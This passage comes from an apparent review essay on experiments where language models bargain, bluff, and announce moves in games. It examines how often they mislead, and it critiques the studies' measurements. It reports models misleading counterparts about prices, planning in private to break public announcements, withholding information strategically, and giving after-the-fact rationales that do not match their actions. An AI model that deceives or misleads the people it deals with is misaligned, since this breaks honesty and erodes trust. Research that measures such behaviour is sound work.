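Few other experiments give a model a private fact and a stated conflict of interest, and none found so far has a benchmark as exact as the partition. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two models bargained over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. The seller's lowest acceptable price was always below the buyer's highest, so both could always gain from a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a free-text message. If the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Depending on the condition, both sides, only one or neither knew the other's limit.

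Informed models tried to mislead. One seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". A separate model, GPT-5.2, rated the honesty of each informed party from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying. When only one side was informed, the five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the level for misleading but technically true claims. Uninformed models were mildly credulous, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale.

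This gave the informed side no advantage. Informed sellers took only 28 to 42 percent of the available gain, and informed buyers took 32 to 37 percent. When both sides were fully informed, they split the gain almost evenly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, in which the uninformed party opened with an extreme price and the informed party made concessions towards it.

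They describe this as the opposite of what game theory predicts, since the informed side should be able to take most of the gain. But the theory they cite covers take-it-or-leave-it offers and strategic delay, while their models made simultaneous offers over several rounds, a setting in which many outcomes can be stable. The comparison is therefore looser than the one with the Crawford–Sobel partition. Unlike the benchmark with numbers, though, this experiment gave the sender an actual counterpart to mislead. The counterpart was fairly trusting, and shading the truth still didn't earn the sender more. A model that has information and is willing to mislead may still be poor at profiting from the combination.

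### Claims that the receiver can challenge

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses a game closer to liar's dice. Each player privately receives a value from 1 to 6 and claims a value at least that high. Each also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points, and the honest player gains 2. This isn't cheap talk, because claims affect payoffs directly and can be challenged.

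In the computed equilibrium, players with a 1 claim 5 or 6, players with a 2 claim 3 or 4, and everyone else tells the truth. These strategies make the other player indifferent about whether to challenge. For example, a third of the players who claim 4 are bluffing with a 2, so a challenge gains 4 points a third of the time and loses 2 points otherwise, for an average of zero. Players with a value of 3 or less bluff two thirds of the time, since those with a 1 or 2 always bluff and those with a 3 never do.

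Bluffing rates ranged from 11 to 73 percent across the models with usable data. Pooled over models, they were between 48 and 64 percent depending on the round, so on average these senders too were more truthful than the equilibrium predicts, though Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't claim that it is the only equilibrium. More importantly, for every model they could test, they rejected the equilibrium's rules about which values a sender should bluff with. Assuming that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices as well as or better than any of the equilibrium models they tried. A model whose overall rate was close to the equilibrium's two thirds therefore matched it by coincidence.

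How often GPT-4o-mini bluffed, or misstated its value, depended on the prompt's wording. It bluffed 8 percent of the time when the prompt told the game as a story, and 65 to 67 percent when the prompt gave only a formal description or the bare payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58 to 59 percent of the time under all three prompts. The benchmark of Hasani Balyani and colleagues found a small framing effect, but the contrast is weaker than it looks because their information score doesn't measure how often a sender misstates its value. The prompts also differed in content, since only the story used the word "bluff" and only the other two restated the range of legal claims each round.

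These figures correct a first release whose errors resembled the decoder's. Some reasoning models used up their limit of 1,024 tokens before they answered. The software replaced the empty answers with a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff, including in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 turns. This lowered the pooled bluff rate to about 34 percent, which Pechon-Elkins and Chun then took to be the equilibrium, so the models seemed to be converging on it. A second error recorded a bluff rate of zero for both models under the two plainer wordings. This suggested that removing the story stopped the bluffing, but nearly the opposite was true for GPT-4o-mini.

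### Die rolls and the two-option game

In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the example of someone who rolls a 2 and gets €2 for honesty or up to €6 for a lie. Researchers led by the institute had people delegate the reporting to language models. The institute's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that the models were often more willing than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

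The die-roll result fits poorly with the idea that training has simply made models truthful, but it isn't evidence about strategy. The payment depends only on the report, so the model has no receiver's response to predict, and the wish to cheat comes from the person giving the instruction. In the Crawford–Sobel benchmark, the prompt gives the model an interest of its own and lets it decide how to pursue that interest. The die-roll result suggests that an explicit order to overstate the number might change reports more than the mild wording changes that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tried.

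No one seems to have run a direct counterpart of Gneezy's two-option game with language models as senders yet. It would be useful because a model that chose the better-paid option equally often whether or not it had to lie to get it would show no reluctance to lie as such. Capraro also describes a variant in which the receiver has no choice to make and the payment depends only on whether the sender lies. The sender then doesn't have to guess whether the receiver will believe the message, and it is this guess that makes a report of 0.34 so hard to interpret.

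One part of Erat and Gneezy's *White Lies* (2012) uses payoffs under which a lie helps both players. Such payoffs would be an even stricter test of a model's reluctance to lie. If a model did not tell even that lie, but added its bias to the number it reported whenever the prompt gave it a bias, it would be treating the number as something other than a statement of fact.

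## Announcing one's own move in one-shot games

In other experiments, the sender's private information is its own next move. Unlike a roofer who misstates how much of a roof is worn, a player who announces "heads" hasn't yet said anything false, because it can still play heads. Experimenters therefore wait for each move and count how often the moves differ from the messages, which is easy and requires no decoder.

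A mismatch does not necessarily mean deception. A player may miscalculate, change its mind or adjust to what the others have announced, and a false announcement can't mislead a receiver that ignores announcements. Deception in the ordinary sense also requires the sender to try to create a false belief, and a sender can try to do this without a mismatch. For example, a player that expects the receiver to do the opposite of whatever the player recommends can mislead by announcing the truth.

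### What equilibrium says about announcements

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Suppose the receiver wins a dollar from the sender if the choices match and loses a dollar if they differ. Before choosing, the sender announces a move. If the sender plays heads more than half the time after saying "heads", a receiver who knows this will play heads too, and the sender would do better to switch to tails. If the sender plays heads less than half the time, the receiver will play tails and the sender should switch to heads. The only stable arrangement is for the sender to play each side half the time after every message it uses. If it says "heads" in a share $q$ of rounds, then

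$$\Pr(\text{mismatch})=q\cdot\tfrac12+(1-q)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

So a sender in equilibrium breaks its word half the time without deceiving anyone. If it broke its word 80 percent of the time, its announcements would reveal information about its move. The receiver could assume the opposite of each announcement, win four rounds in five and gain an average of 60 cents a round.

In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2001) studied an asymmetric version of this game, based on the Allies' choice between attacking Calais and Normandy in 1944. Attacking a defended site gains nothing. Attacking an undefended Normandy is worth 1, and attacking an undefended Calais is worth more, say 1.4, because Calais is closer to England. With these payoffs, the equilibrium has the Allies attacking Calais with probability 1/2.4, or about 42 percent, and gaining 0.58 on average, while the Germans ignore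 the Allies' announcement. The announced and actual targets therefore differ 58 percent of the time if the Allies always announce Calais and 42 percent of the time if they always announce Normandy, so the benchmark mismatch rate of one half applies to the symmetric game but not to this one.

This equilibrium can't explain why anyone would stage a feint. Crawford explains it by assuming that some players don't reason all the way to equilibrium. Suppose half of German commanders believe the message, a sixth do the opposite of what it suggests, and the remaining third are fully rational. When fully rational attackers are rare enough, the fully rational defenders guard Calais, where a surprise attack would hurt them most. An Allied commander who feints at Calais and attacks Normandy then succeeds against both the believers and the rational defenders, for an average gain of 0.83. Feinting at Normandy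 and attacking Calais works only against the believers and gains 0.70. Both gains exceed the equilibrium payoff of 0.58, and both depend on having enough receivers who react predictably to messages.

Talk can do more in a Stag Hunt, because the players have a common interest in coordinating. Suppose each hunter chooses between a hare, worth 10 whatever the partner does, and a stag, worth 20 to each if both hunt it and nothing to a hunter who tries alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A hunter should choose stag only if the partner is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, so two hunters who would each prefer the stag can still end up with hares. Announcing "stag" can prevent this. If the partner believes the announcement, the sender's best move is to carry it out. A sender who intends to hunt hare gets 10 either way, so has nothing to gain by lying.

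That last point depends on the payoffs. If hares were worth 12 when the partner was away chasing stag, every hunter would want the partner to chase stag. Even those who planned to hunt hare would say "stag", so the announcement would be much less credible.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting regardless of what the other does, so both defect in equilibrium, whatever they announce. A player who always promises to cooperate and then defects has a mismatch rate of 100 percent, and one who always announces defection and then defects has a rate of zero, but both are playing the equilibrium strategy. A raw mismatch rate therefore can't show how close a model is to equilibrium unless equilibrium play allows only one rate, as it does in Matching Pennies.

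### Talk among models in coordination games

Some language models use announcements to coordinate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a pilot study from 2025, four different models played a four-player Stag Hunt. Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 percent when each player could send a single word first. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, it rose from 52.2 to 100 percent. One would expect these increases if a word moves a group from one equilibrium to the other.

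The effect doesn't always appear. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) gave models cooperative or selfish personalities and several ways of sending messages. Messages mattered less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Stag Hunt, as theory predicts. But in Stag Hunt they sometimes reduced cooperation, which fell to 27 percent in pairs with mixed personalities when the players could write in ordinary language. Messages help if both players treat "stag" as a plan, but a player has good reason not to if its partner has been prompted to be selfish.

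### Free messages and no instruction to deceive

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) directly examined whether senders meant what they said, which cooperation rates don't show. In this preregistered experiment, each of 18 models played a game with two players and two moves, and could first write the other player any message. The prompt didn't tell the model to deceive. Taylor and Bergen ran 144 trials per condition and varied the payoffs, the order of play, and whether the prompt included a reminder that lying is wrong.

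Two comparisons tested whether the payoffs affected how often models misreported their move. Four of the 18 models changed their rate in the comparison involving Stag Hunt, and 11 did in the other. (Taylor and Bergen's discussion mentions only one model for Stag Hunt, a number left over from an earlier version of the paper.) Eleven models responded to the order of play and eight to the reminder.

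With 18 models tested separately at the usual 5 percent threshold, about one per comparison would pass by chance even if none responded to anything. Four or more would pass about 1 percent of the time if the tests were independent, so the four passes in Stag Hunt are probably not all due to chance, though one of them easily could be. The counts of 8 and 11 are much harder to explain by chance. For a model that misreports about half of its moves, 144 trials per condition can reliably detect only a change of roughly 17 percentage points or more, so some of the models that didn't pass may also have responded a little.

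Varying the order of play gives the best evidence of strategy, because it changes whether a false message can still influence the other player's choice without changing the payoffs. If a model sends false messages because it misreads the payoff table, or because it habitually writes something friendly and then picks the move with the bigger number, it should send them equally often in either order. A model that misreports its move more often when the message can still change the outcome is responding to what the message can achieve.

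The results of the other two manipulations are easier to explain without assuming that a model chooses its message strategically. New payoffs can change which move a model prefers, and if its message stays the same, the mismatch rate changes even if the model ignored the payoffs when choosing its message. The reminder tests whether a model follows an instruction about honesty, which it could do without working out whether lying would raise its payoff. I would still want separate counts of messages and moves for the order-of-play manipulation, since a mismatch rate can't show which of the two the model changed.

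Models that scored higher on a reasoning benchmark also tended to misreport their moves more, with a correlation of 0.59 across 17 models. Taylor and Bergen report a p-value of 0.12, which looks like a misprint, since a correlation of that size across 17 models gives a p-value of about 0.013. The link is therefore probably real, but high-scoring models also tend to be newer and larger, and any of these differences could explain it.

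### Why models misreport in Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt mismatches are puzzling because lying gains the model nothing. In Taylor and Bergen's version, the safe move, B, yields 10 whatever the partner does, so a model that announces A and then plays B gets the same 10 it would have got by announcing B.

One explanation is self-protection. The model announces A sincerely, aiming for both players to choose it, but then stops expecting its partner to do so and takes the sure 10 from B. A partner who trusted the announcement still loses out. The other explanation is that the model handles the numbers badly. It may not notice that B yields the same payoff whatever its partner chooses, and so may believe that it gains by luring the partner into A. Under this explanation, the model either intends to deceive but is wrong about the payoff, or has no coherent plan.

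Varying the sure payoff would help distinguish self-protection from a failure to read the table. A self-protecting player should switch to B more often as the sure payoff rises from 2 to 18, and should hardly ever switch at 2. A player who can't read the table should show a weaker pattern or none. It would also help to ask each model what payoff it would get from B if its partner played A, much as Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked their senders about ideal actions.

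The Weakest Link game, essentially a Stag Hunt with more players and six levels of effort, offers some indirect evidence. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. If everyone else will choose 4, the best reply is 4, but a nervous player will choose less. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models this game along with the other players' announcements. Six never chose less than the lowest announced effort, so they did not guard against a partner falling short. This counts somewhat against self-protection as a general habit. Several models made plain mistakes with the numbers. The prompts and payoffs also differ from Taylor and Bergen's, so the question remains open.

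### Announcements that the model did not choose

The Weakest Link results come from a larger experiment on broken promises, in which Shi and colleagues used six games, each played once in groups of three, four or five. In three of the games, players choose between two moves. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, somebody has to bear a cost or everyone suffers; in the Diner's Dilemma, friends split a restaurant bill equally; and in the El Farol Bar game, a night out is fun only if fewer than half the group go. Players choose among six moves in the other three games, which are a fishing game in which the lake collapses if the total catch is too high, a Public Goods game in which players contribute tokens to a shared pot, and Weakest Link.

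Shi and colleagues assigned all the announcements, including the model's own, so that every model would face the same situations. Their prompt listed what the model had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, instructed it to maximize its payout, and asked for its actual move and a brief reason. The other players existed only in the prompt. The most common of five answers counted as the model's decision.

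On average, the models' moves differed from their assigned announcements in 56.6 percent of cases. The design itself produces a high rate, so this figure is not a direct measure of lying. For each possible announcement by the others, Shi and colleagues tested every announcement the model could have made. The moves of a player that ignores its own announcement would therefore differ from it in 50 percent of cases when there are two moves and 83 percent when there are six. Over the six games, that comes to 66.7 percent, which is also GPT-5-mini's overall rate. The last column of the table comes from a separate check, in which GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations.

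| Model | Mismatches, two-move games | Mismatches, six-move games | All games | Mismatches explained without mentioning the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Player who ignores its own announcement* | *50%* | *83%* | *67%* | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 81% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 82% | 64% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 56% | 59% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 51% | 57% | 26% |
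| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 62% | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 41% | 70% | 56% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 55% | 53% | 54% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 44% | 15% | 29% | 59% |

On average, the models followed their assigned announcements 56.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than indifference would predict. A player who deliberately followed the announcement in 15 percent of cases and chose without regard to it in the rest would produce the same figure.

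The Public Goods game allows the cleanest comparison with equilibrium. The pot grows by half and everyone shares it equally, so in a group of three a contributed token returns only half a token to the player who gave it. Contributing nothing is therefore the best move whatever anyone has announced, and a player who always does so mismatches its own announcement in 83 percent of cases. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B almost always contributed nothing. The mismatch rate across all nine models averaged only 55 percent, because the others often contributed what they had announced, and Qwen3-30B always did. No model ever gave more than it had announced. Models that departed from equilibrium did so towards keeping their word, just as the senders who reported a number revealed more than equilibrium allows.

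Models with similar mismatch rates can behave in opposite ways. In the three-player Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 both departed from their announcements half the time, but GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish, which is the equilibrium choice, while DeepSeek-v3.2 always ordered the cheap one. In the three-player El Farol game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its announcement in all six situations. If the others kept their word, this raised its payoff in three situations and lowered it in the other three. Neither honesty nor a best reply to the announcements would produce that pattern.

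### Who gains from the broken announcement

Shi and colleagues sorted the mismatches by how they would affect the player and the group if everyone else did as announced. A *win-win* deviation raises the player's payoff without hurting the group. A *selfish* one raises it at the group's expense, an *altruistic* one helps the group without benefiting the player, and a *sabotaging* one benefits neither. Many situations don't allow every kind of deviation, so each rate below is calculated only from situations where that kind was possible.

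| Kind of deviation | How often models took it when they could |
|---|---|
| Win-win | 72.9% |
| Selfish | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | 19.3% |

One of their examples shows that a "lie" can be harmless here. Three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish. The model has announced 2 and the others have announced 4 each, for a total of 10. If all three keep their word, everyone gets nothing. If the model catches 1 instead, the lake survives and all three keep their fish, yet this counts as a win-win lie.

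The models' lower rate of selfish deviations, 38.4 percent against 72.9 percent for win-win ones, is poor evidence of restraint. Shi and colleagues interpret the gap as showing that models are more willing to break their word when nobody gets hurt, but the selfish average includes games such as Weakest Link, where a selfish deviation is possible but a win-win one always earns more. A player there who puts in less than the others' lowest effort hurts the group and earns less than one who matches it, so a model that cared only about its payout would also avoid the selfish option. In the Diner's Dilemma and the Public Goods game, where the only profitable deviations are selfish, the models took them about 75 and 66 percent of the time, close to the win-win rate.

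The sabotage rate is also hard to interpret because it counts deviations that don't affect the outcome. When the other two fishermen announce a total of ten fish, the lake is lost whatever the third does, but the third still counts as a saboteur if he departs from his own announcement. In other cases the player may have been gambling, as when someone announces that they will volunteer and then doesn't, betting that another player will.

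### Whether the models noticed

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for all 20,428 mismatched answers, from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (reasoning about privacy, other players' likely deviations or game theory). They conclude that most models break promises without expressing awareness that they are doing so. About half of the explanations got a 1, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano account for 45 percent of those. The conclusion also depends on whether a 3, the rating for neutral phrases such as "reconsidering", counts as awareness.

 

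If only ratings of 1 and 2 count as unaware, most mismatches were unaware for four of the nine models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-v3.2. Most mismatches were unaware for a majority of the models only if a rating of 3 also counts as unaware.

A brief explanation that leaves out the announcement is also weak evidence that the model overlooked it. A player may not mention the announcement because they consider it irrelevant, as it is under equilibrium reasoning in the Public Goods game. Some explanations don't fit the recorded move. Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded catch was five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", and received a 5 for strategic awareness. The experimenters had assigned that announcement, so the model must have invented the strategy afterwards.

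Shi and colleagues argue that models that depart from assigned announcements would probably also depart from their own. That doesn't follow, because a model may ignore an assigned announcement since it didn't choose to make it, and may also deliberately write a false announcement of its own. *When Agents Lie* (2026) found that when models in repeated games planned privately before announcing, they had already planned to break most of the commitments they broke.

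## Repeated games and groups of models

A roofer who exaggerates to a stranger loses nothing by it. A roofer who hopes for repeat business might, because the homeowner sees the old tiles come off and learns how worn the roof was. Suppose the homeowner trusts the roofer's exact figure until the first exaggeration, and from then on the two fall back on the coarse advice of the one-shot equilibrium. With a bias of 0.04, the roofer's average loss per job is 0.0016 under exact truth-telling and 0.0148 under coarse advice. Exaggerating to a trusting homeowner brings the loss down to zero, so a lie saves $b^2=0.0016$ once and adds 0.0132 to the loss on every later job. If another job follows each one with probability $\delta$, the roofer can expect $\delta/(1-\delta)$ later jobs, and honesty pays when

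$$b^2\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,L$$

where $L=0.0132$ is the receiver's average loss in the partition. The condition holds for any $\delta$ above 0.11, so a one-in-nine chance of another job is enough to make exact advice credible.

A record of honest advice doesn't prove honest intentions. In a 1985 model by the economist Joel Sobel, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth for a while so that the receiver will believe a later, more valuable lie.

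Repetition also makes equilibrium a weaker benchmark. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, as Lorè and Heydari (2026) note in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*. This follows from the *folk theorem*: when players care enough about the future and don't know when the game will end, equilibria can support almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. A known last round removes the cooperative equilibria in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody cooperates in the last round, so cooperating in the round before earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But whether or not the players know when the game will end, equilibrium still predicts that no player gets less than it could guarantee by its own choices.

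### Plans, announcements and moves

*When Agents Lie* had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play the six games from the one-shot promise-breaking study in groups of five for ten rounds. Each round, every model first wrote a private plan with its intended move and announcement. The models then announced their moves in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier announcements, and finally chose their actual moves. Afterwards they saw everyone's announcements, moves and payoffs, and scored each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The next round's planning prompt included those scores.

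A mismatch between a model's announcement and its action counts as planned if the announcement already differed from the move in its private plan. Each cell below gives the mismatch rate in groups where every player is the same model, followed by the share of those mismatches that were planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% / 100% | 27% / 98% | 98% / 100% |
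| El Farol Bar | 49% / 32% | 37% / 74% | 99% / 100% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% / 4% | 62% / 44% | 66% / 87% |
| Fishing game | 74% / 54% | 54% / 89% | 10% / 28% |
| Public Goods | 26% / 92% | 20% / 92% | 88% / 95% |
| Weakest Link | 15% / 76% | 0% / – | 25% / 75% |

In the four conditions with the most mismatches, the models had planned more than 90 percent of them. Across all the games, the planned share was 65 percent for GPT-5.2, 74 percent for Claude and 93 percent for Llama. Mismatch rates varied from 0 to 62 percent for Claude, 15 to 97 percent for GPT-5.2 and 10 to 99 percent for Llama, so a model's rate in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The paper states that the same model can range from 0 to 98.6 percent, but the lower figure is Claude's and the higher is Llama's.

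The planning prompt probably raised the planned share. It asked for the intended move and the announcement as separate items, which suggests that the two might differ, and told the model to maximize its outcome. Later prompts included the model's plan, so a model that simply followed it would carry out whatever it had written. The plan is good evidence that the model chose the mismatch in advance, but weaker evidence that it would have done so without the planning prompt.

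GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma is the clearest exception, since only 4 percent of its mismatches were planned. Shi's (2026) master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception*, suggests that the model sincerely announced it would volunteer, then withdrew after seeing that others had also offered. Withdrawing is reasonable for one player, but nobody volunteers if every player does it.

### What the history changed

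In several games, mismatches became rarer over the rounds. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2's mismatch rate fell from 97 percent in the first round to 5 percent in the last, and Claude's fell from 100 percent to 8 percent. The payoffs show that the declines had different causes. GPT-5.2's average payoff ended at 5.03, close to the 5.00 that players get when nobody contributes, so it had mostly stopped promising contributions. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which implies that by the end each player contributed about two of its five tokens, mostly as announced. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's mismatch rate fell from 100 percent to 6 percent after a single round because it changed its announcements while still ordering the expensive dish.

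The next table compares average payoffs with the payoff a player can guarantee itself under each game's rules. No equilibrium can give the player less than that.

| Game | Guaranteed payoff | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.99 |
| Public Goods | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.59 | 5.38 |
| Weakest Link | 0 | 0.62 | 5.00 | 2.44 |
| Fishing game | 0 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 2.05 |
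| El Farol Bar | 0 | −0.88 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 0 | −0.73 | −1.39 | −0.38 |

All three models averaged less than zero in the Volunteer's Dilemma, although a player who always volunteers gets exactly zero. Their play therefore doesn't fit any equilibrium of the one-shot or repeated game. Llama's shortfall came entirely from the first round, when nobody volunteered, but Claude's average payoff was negative in every round.

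Llama's play in El Farol isn't an equilibrium either, although its average payoff isn't below zero. The Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. Any one of them could have gone once, earned 10 and then stayed home for the rest of the game, and the others could not have taken that gain away by punishing it.

In Weakest Link, by contrast, the Claude agents played the game's best equilibrium. All five announced full effort and delivered it in every round. Full effort is each player's best reply when the others give full effort, so the announcements were credible even without reputations.

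The Llama agents also did better than the one-shot equilibrium in the Diner's Dilemma. They announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. A repeated-game equilibrium could support the cheap orders. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.80 once but loses 1.00 in every later round if the others retaliate permanently, so a diner who expects at least 3.8 more rounds should stay with the cheap dish. But the prompts never state that another round will follow, although scoring the other players hints at it. A model that expects no future rounds has no reason, in theory, to protect its reputation, so the experiment is a better test of how models respond to past rounds than of whether they try to influence future ones.

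Repetition may also help less when partners change, because a reputation is worth little to a player whose next partner hasn't seen its record. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. According to *When Agents Lie*, it also found that repetition leads to cooperation, but that this cooperation deteriorates when the other players vary.

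### Groups that mix models

The experiment also placed one or two agents of one model in a group of agents of another. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first earned an average of 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. When the Llama agent announced last, after hearing the others, both gaps widened.

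The paper's explanation for the gaps fits its own figures poorly. The paper claims that Llama treats the announcements as commitments and orders the cheap dish when the others promise to, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. The payoffs imply that the majority always ordered the expensive dish, and that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 percent with Claude. The GPT-5.2 agents announced a dish they did not order 79 percent of the time, and the Claude agents 14 percent. Llama therefore ordered the cheap dish more often when the others mostly announced the expensive one. Agents in all-Llama groups also ordered the cheap dish after the others announced the expensive one. A simpler explanation is that Llama often orders the cheap dish whatever the others announce.

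The payoff gaps don't always mean that one model exploits another, either. The paper's text puts the gaps in El Farol below 0.40, but its tables include one of 8.51, for a single Claude among four Llamas. The Claude agent went to the bar and the Llamas stayed home, as they did without it, so its gain didn't lower their payoffs. When two Llamas joined three GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma, the Llamas earned 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. The practical warning still holds, since tests on groups of a single model wouldn't have predicted these payoffs.

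### When models may stay silent

Every model in these games had to announce a move. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues replaced the games with a story to test how much that requirement contributed to the planned deception. Four GPT-5.4 agents scout four regions for a settlement that uses up food and water. In each of ten rounds, an agent writes a private plan, may send one public and one private message, and then moves, gathers, deposits supplies or stays put. Each agent has a one-sentence goal. Aligned agents must ensure the settlement's survival, and competitive agents must end with the most resources. Mixed groups have two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one that must visit every region.

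| Group | Messages per agent per round | Deceptive messages | Rounds with planned deception | Share of those with no deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aligned | 0.86 | 28.65% | 4.75% | 61% |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 19.31% | 10.15% | 85% |
| All competitive | 0.41 | 21.65% | 24.65% | 93% |

The aligned agents' high rate depends heavily on the definition of deception. Shi explains that the classifier compares each report with a log of what the sender has personally seen. It labels any claim about a region the sender has never visited as fabrication, even if the claim is true. It also counts as deceptive any report that nothing happened when something did, and vague wording such as "some" for five units or more. If one scout finds five gold in the mines and a second scout, who has never been there, passes the news on, the second scout's report counts as fabrication. Scouts with a common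 goal have good reason to pass on news, and the aligned agents sent twice as many messages as the competitive ones. Without a count of true second-hand reports, we can't conclude from the 28.65 percent rate that shared goals make models lie more.

Fabrication also rose, from 5–15 percent in the first round to 31–41 percent in the last. Shi links this to growing pressure on the settlement, but notes that the approaching end of the game and a changing mix of events could also explain it.

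Competitive agents mostly planned to withhold information. In 93 percent of the rounds where they planned to deceive, they said nothing or sent only messages that the classifier didn't count as deceptive. Shi and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments found so many planned false promises partly because those experiments required every player to make a promise. An evaluation that checks only messages would miss a sender who plans to mislead by keeping quiet.

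That conclusion is plausible, but this experiment had a leading prompt of its own. The abstract says no prompt referred to deception or strategy, but the prompt Shi reproduces asks the agent to consider "what's in your interest to share or keep private" and to write down "your strategy, including what you will/won't share". In both experiments, the most common form of planned deception was the one the planning prompt had brought up. The second experiment also changed the model, the incentives and the definition of deception, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of allowing silence.

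Both results are consistent with equilibrium, because in equilibrium agents with a common goal can share second-hand news and competing agents can refuse to talk.

### Whether messages make play steadier

Lorè and Heydari studied how messages affect the consistency of a model's choices. They had four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma under six framings. In one condition, each player could send a sentence before every move. They measured how far the average cooperation rate strayed from a smooth curve, and messages reduced this deviation in most combinations of model and framing. For Qwen 2.5 under the neutral framing, it fell from 0.374 to 0.058.

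In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) extended the design to four games and measured how often a player changed its move from one round to the next. Allowing messages reduced the average rate of switching from 63.8 percent to 18.9 percent. Of 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 became significantly steadier and five less steady.

Much of the average comes from Qwen and Granite, which switched moves more than 90 percent of the time without messages. Independent random choices would produce at most 50 percent, so these models were alternating between the two moves. In the game called Harmony, this alternation can't be an equilibrium of any kind, because move A guarantees at least 3 points a round, while two players who alternate together between A and B average 2.5.

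Messages shifted play towards both players choosing A, and payoffs rose in all four games. This steadier play is not necessarily closer to equilibrium. A is the equilibrium move in Harmony, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is cooperation, so the shift moves play away from the one-shot equilibrium, although a repeated-game equilibrium could support it.

To test whether the words mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced only the latest message. The table shows by how many percentage points each replacement reduced the expected switching rate, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean more switching.

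| Model | Partner's real message | Unrelated text | Unrelated text presented as the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.9 | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |

Content clearly matters for Qwen. For Falcon, unrelated text worked about as well as a real message. The latest message did not steady Gemma or Granite, so Granite's large improvement over whole games probably came from earlier messages or from its own messages. But irrelevant text attributed to the partner did worse than a real message in all four models, so what the partner says makes a difference.

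In a further test, Lorè and colleagues varied both the partner's last move and whether its message stressed mutual benefit or self-interest. For Gemma and Granite, the difference between the two messages' effects reversed direction depending on the partner's last move. This is some evidence that models use the sender's past behaviour to interpret a message, as reputation requires, but it doesn't show that they draw the right conclusion from that behaviour.

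### Declaring attacks in a sustainability game

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), models play a game with more room for false announcements. Players build industry and armies, may attack one neighbour a turn, and draw on a shared biosphere whose collapse ruins everyone. Depending on the condition, players can declare future attacks, see how well their neighbours' past declarations matched their actions, and receive explicit permission to lie.

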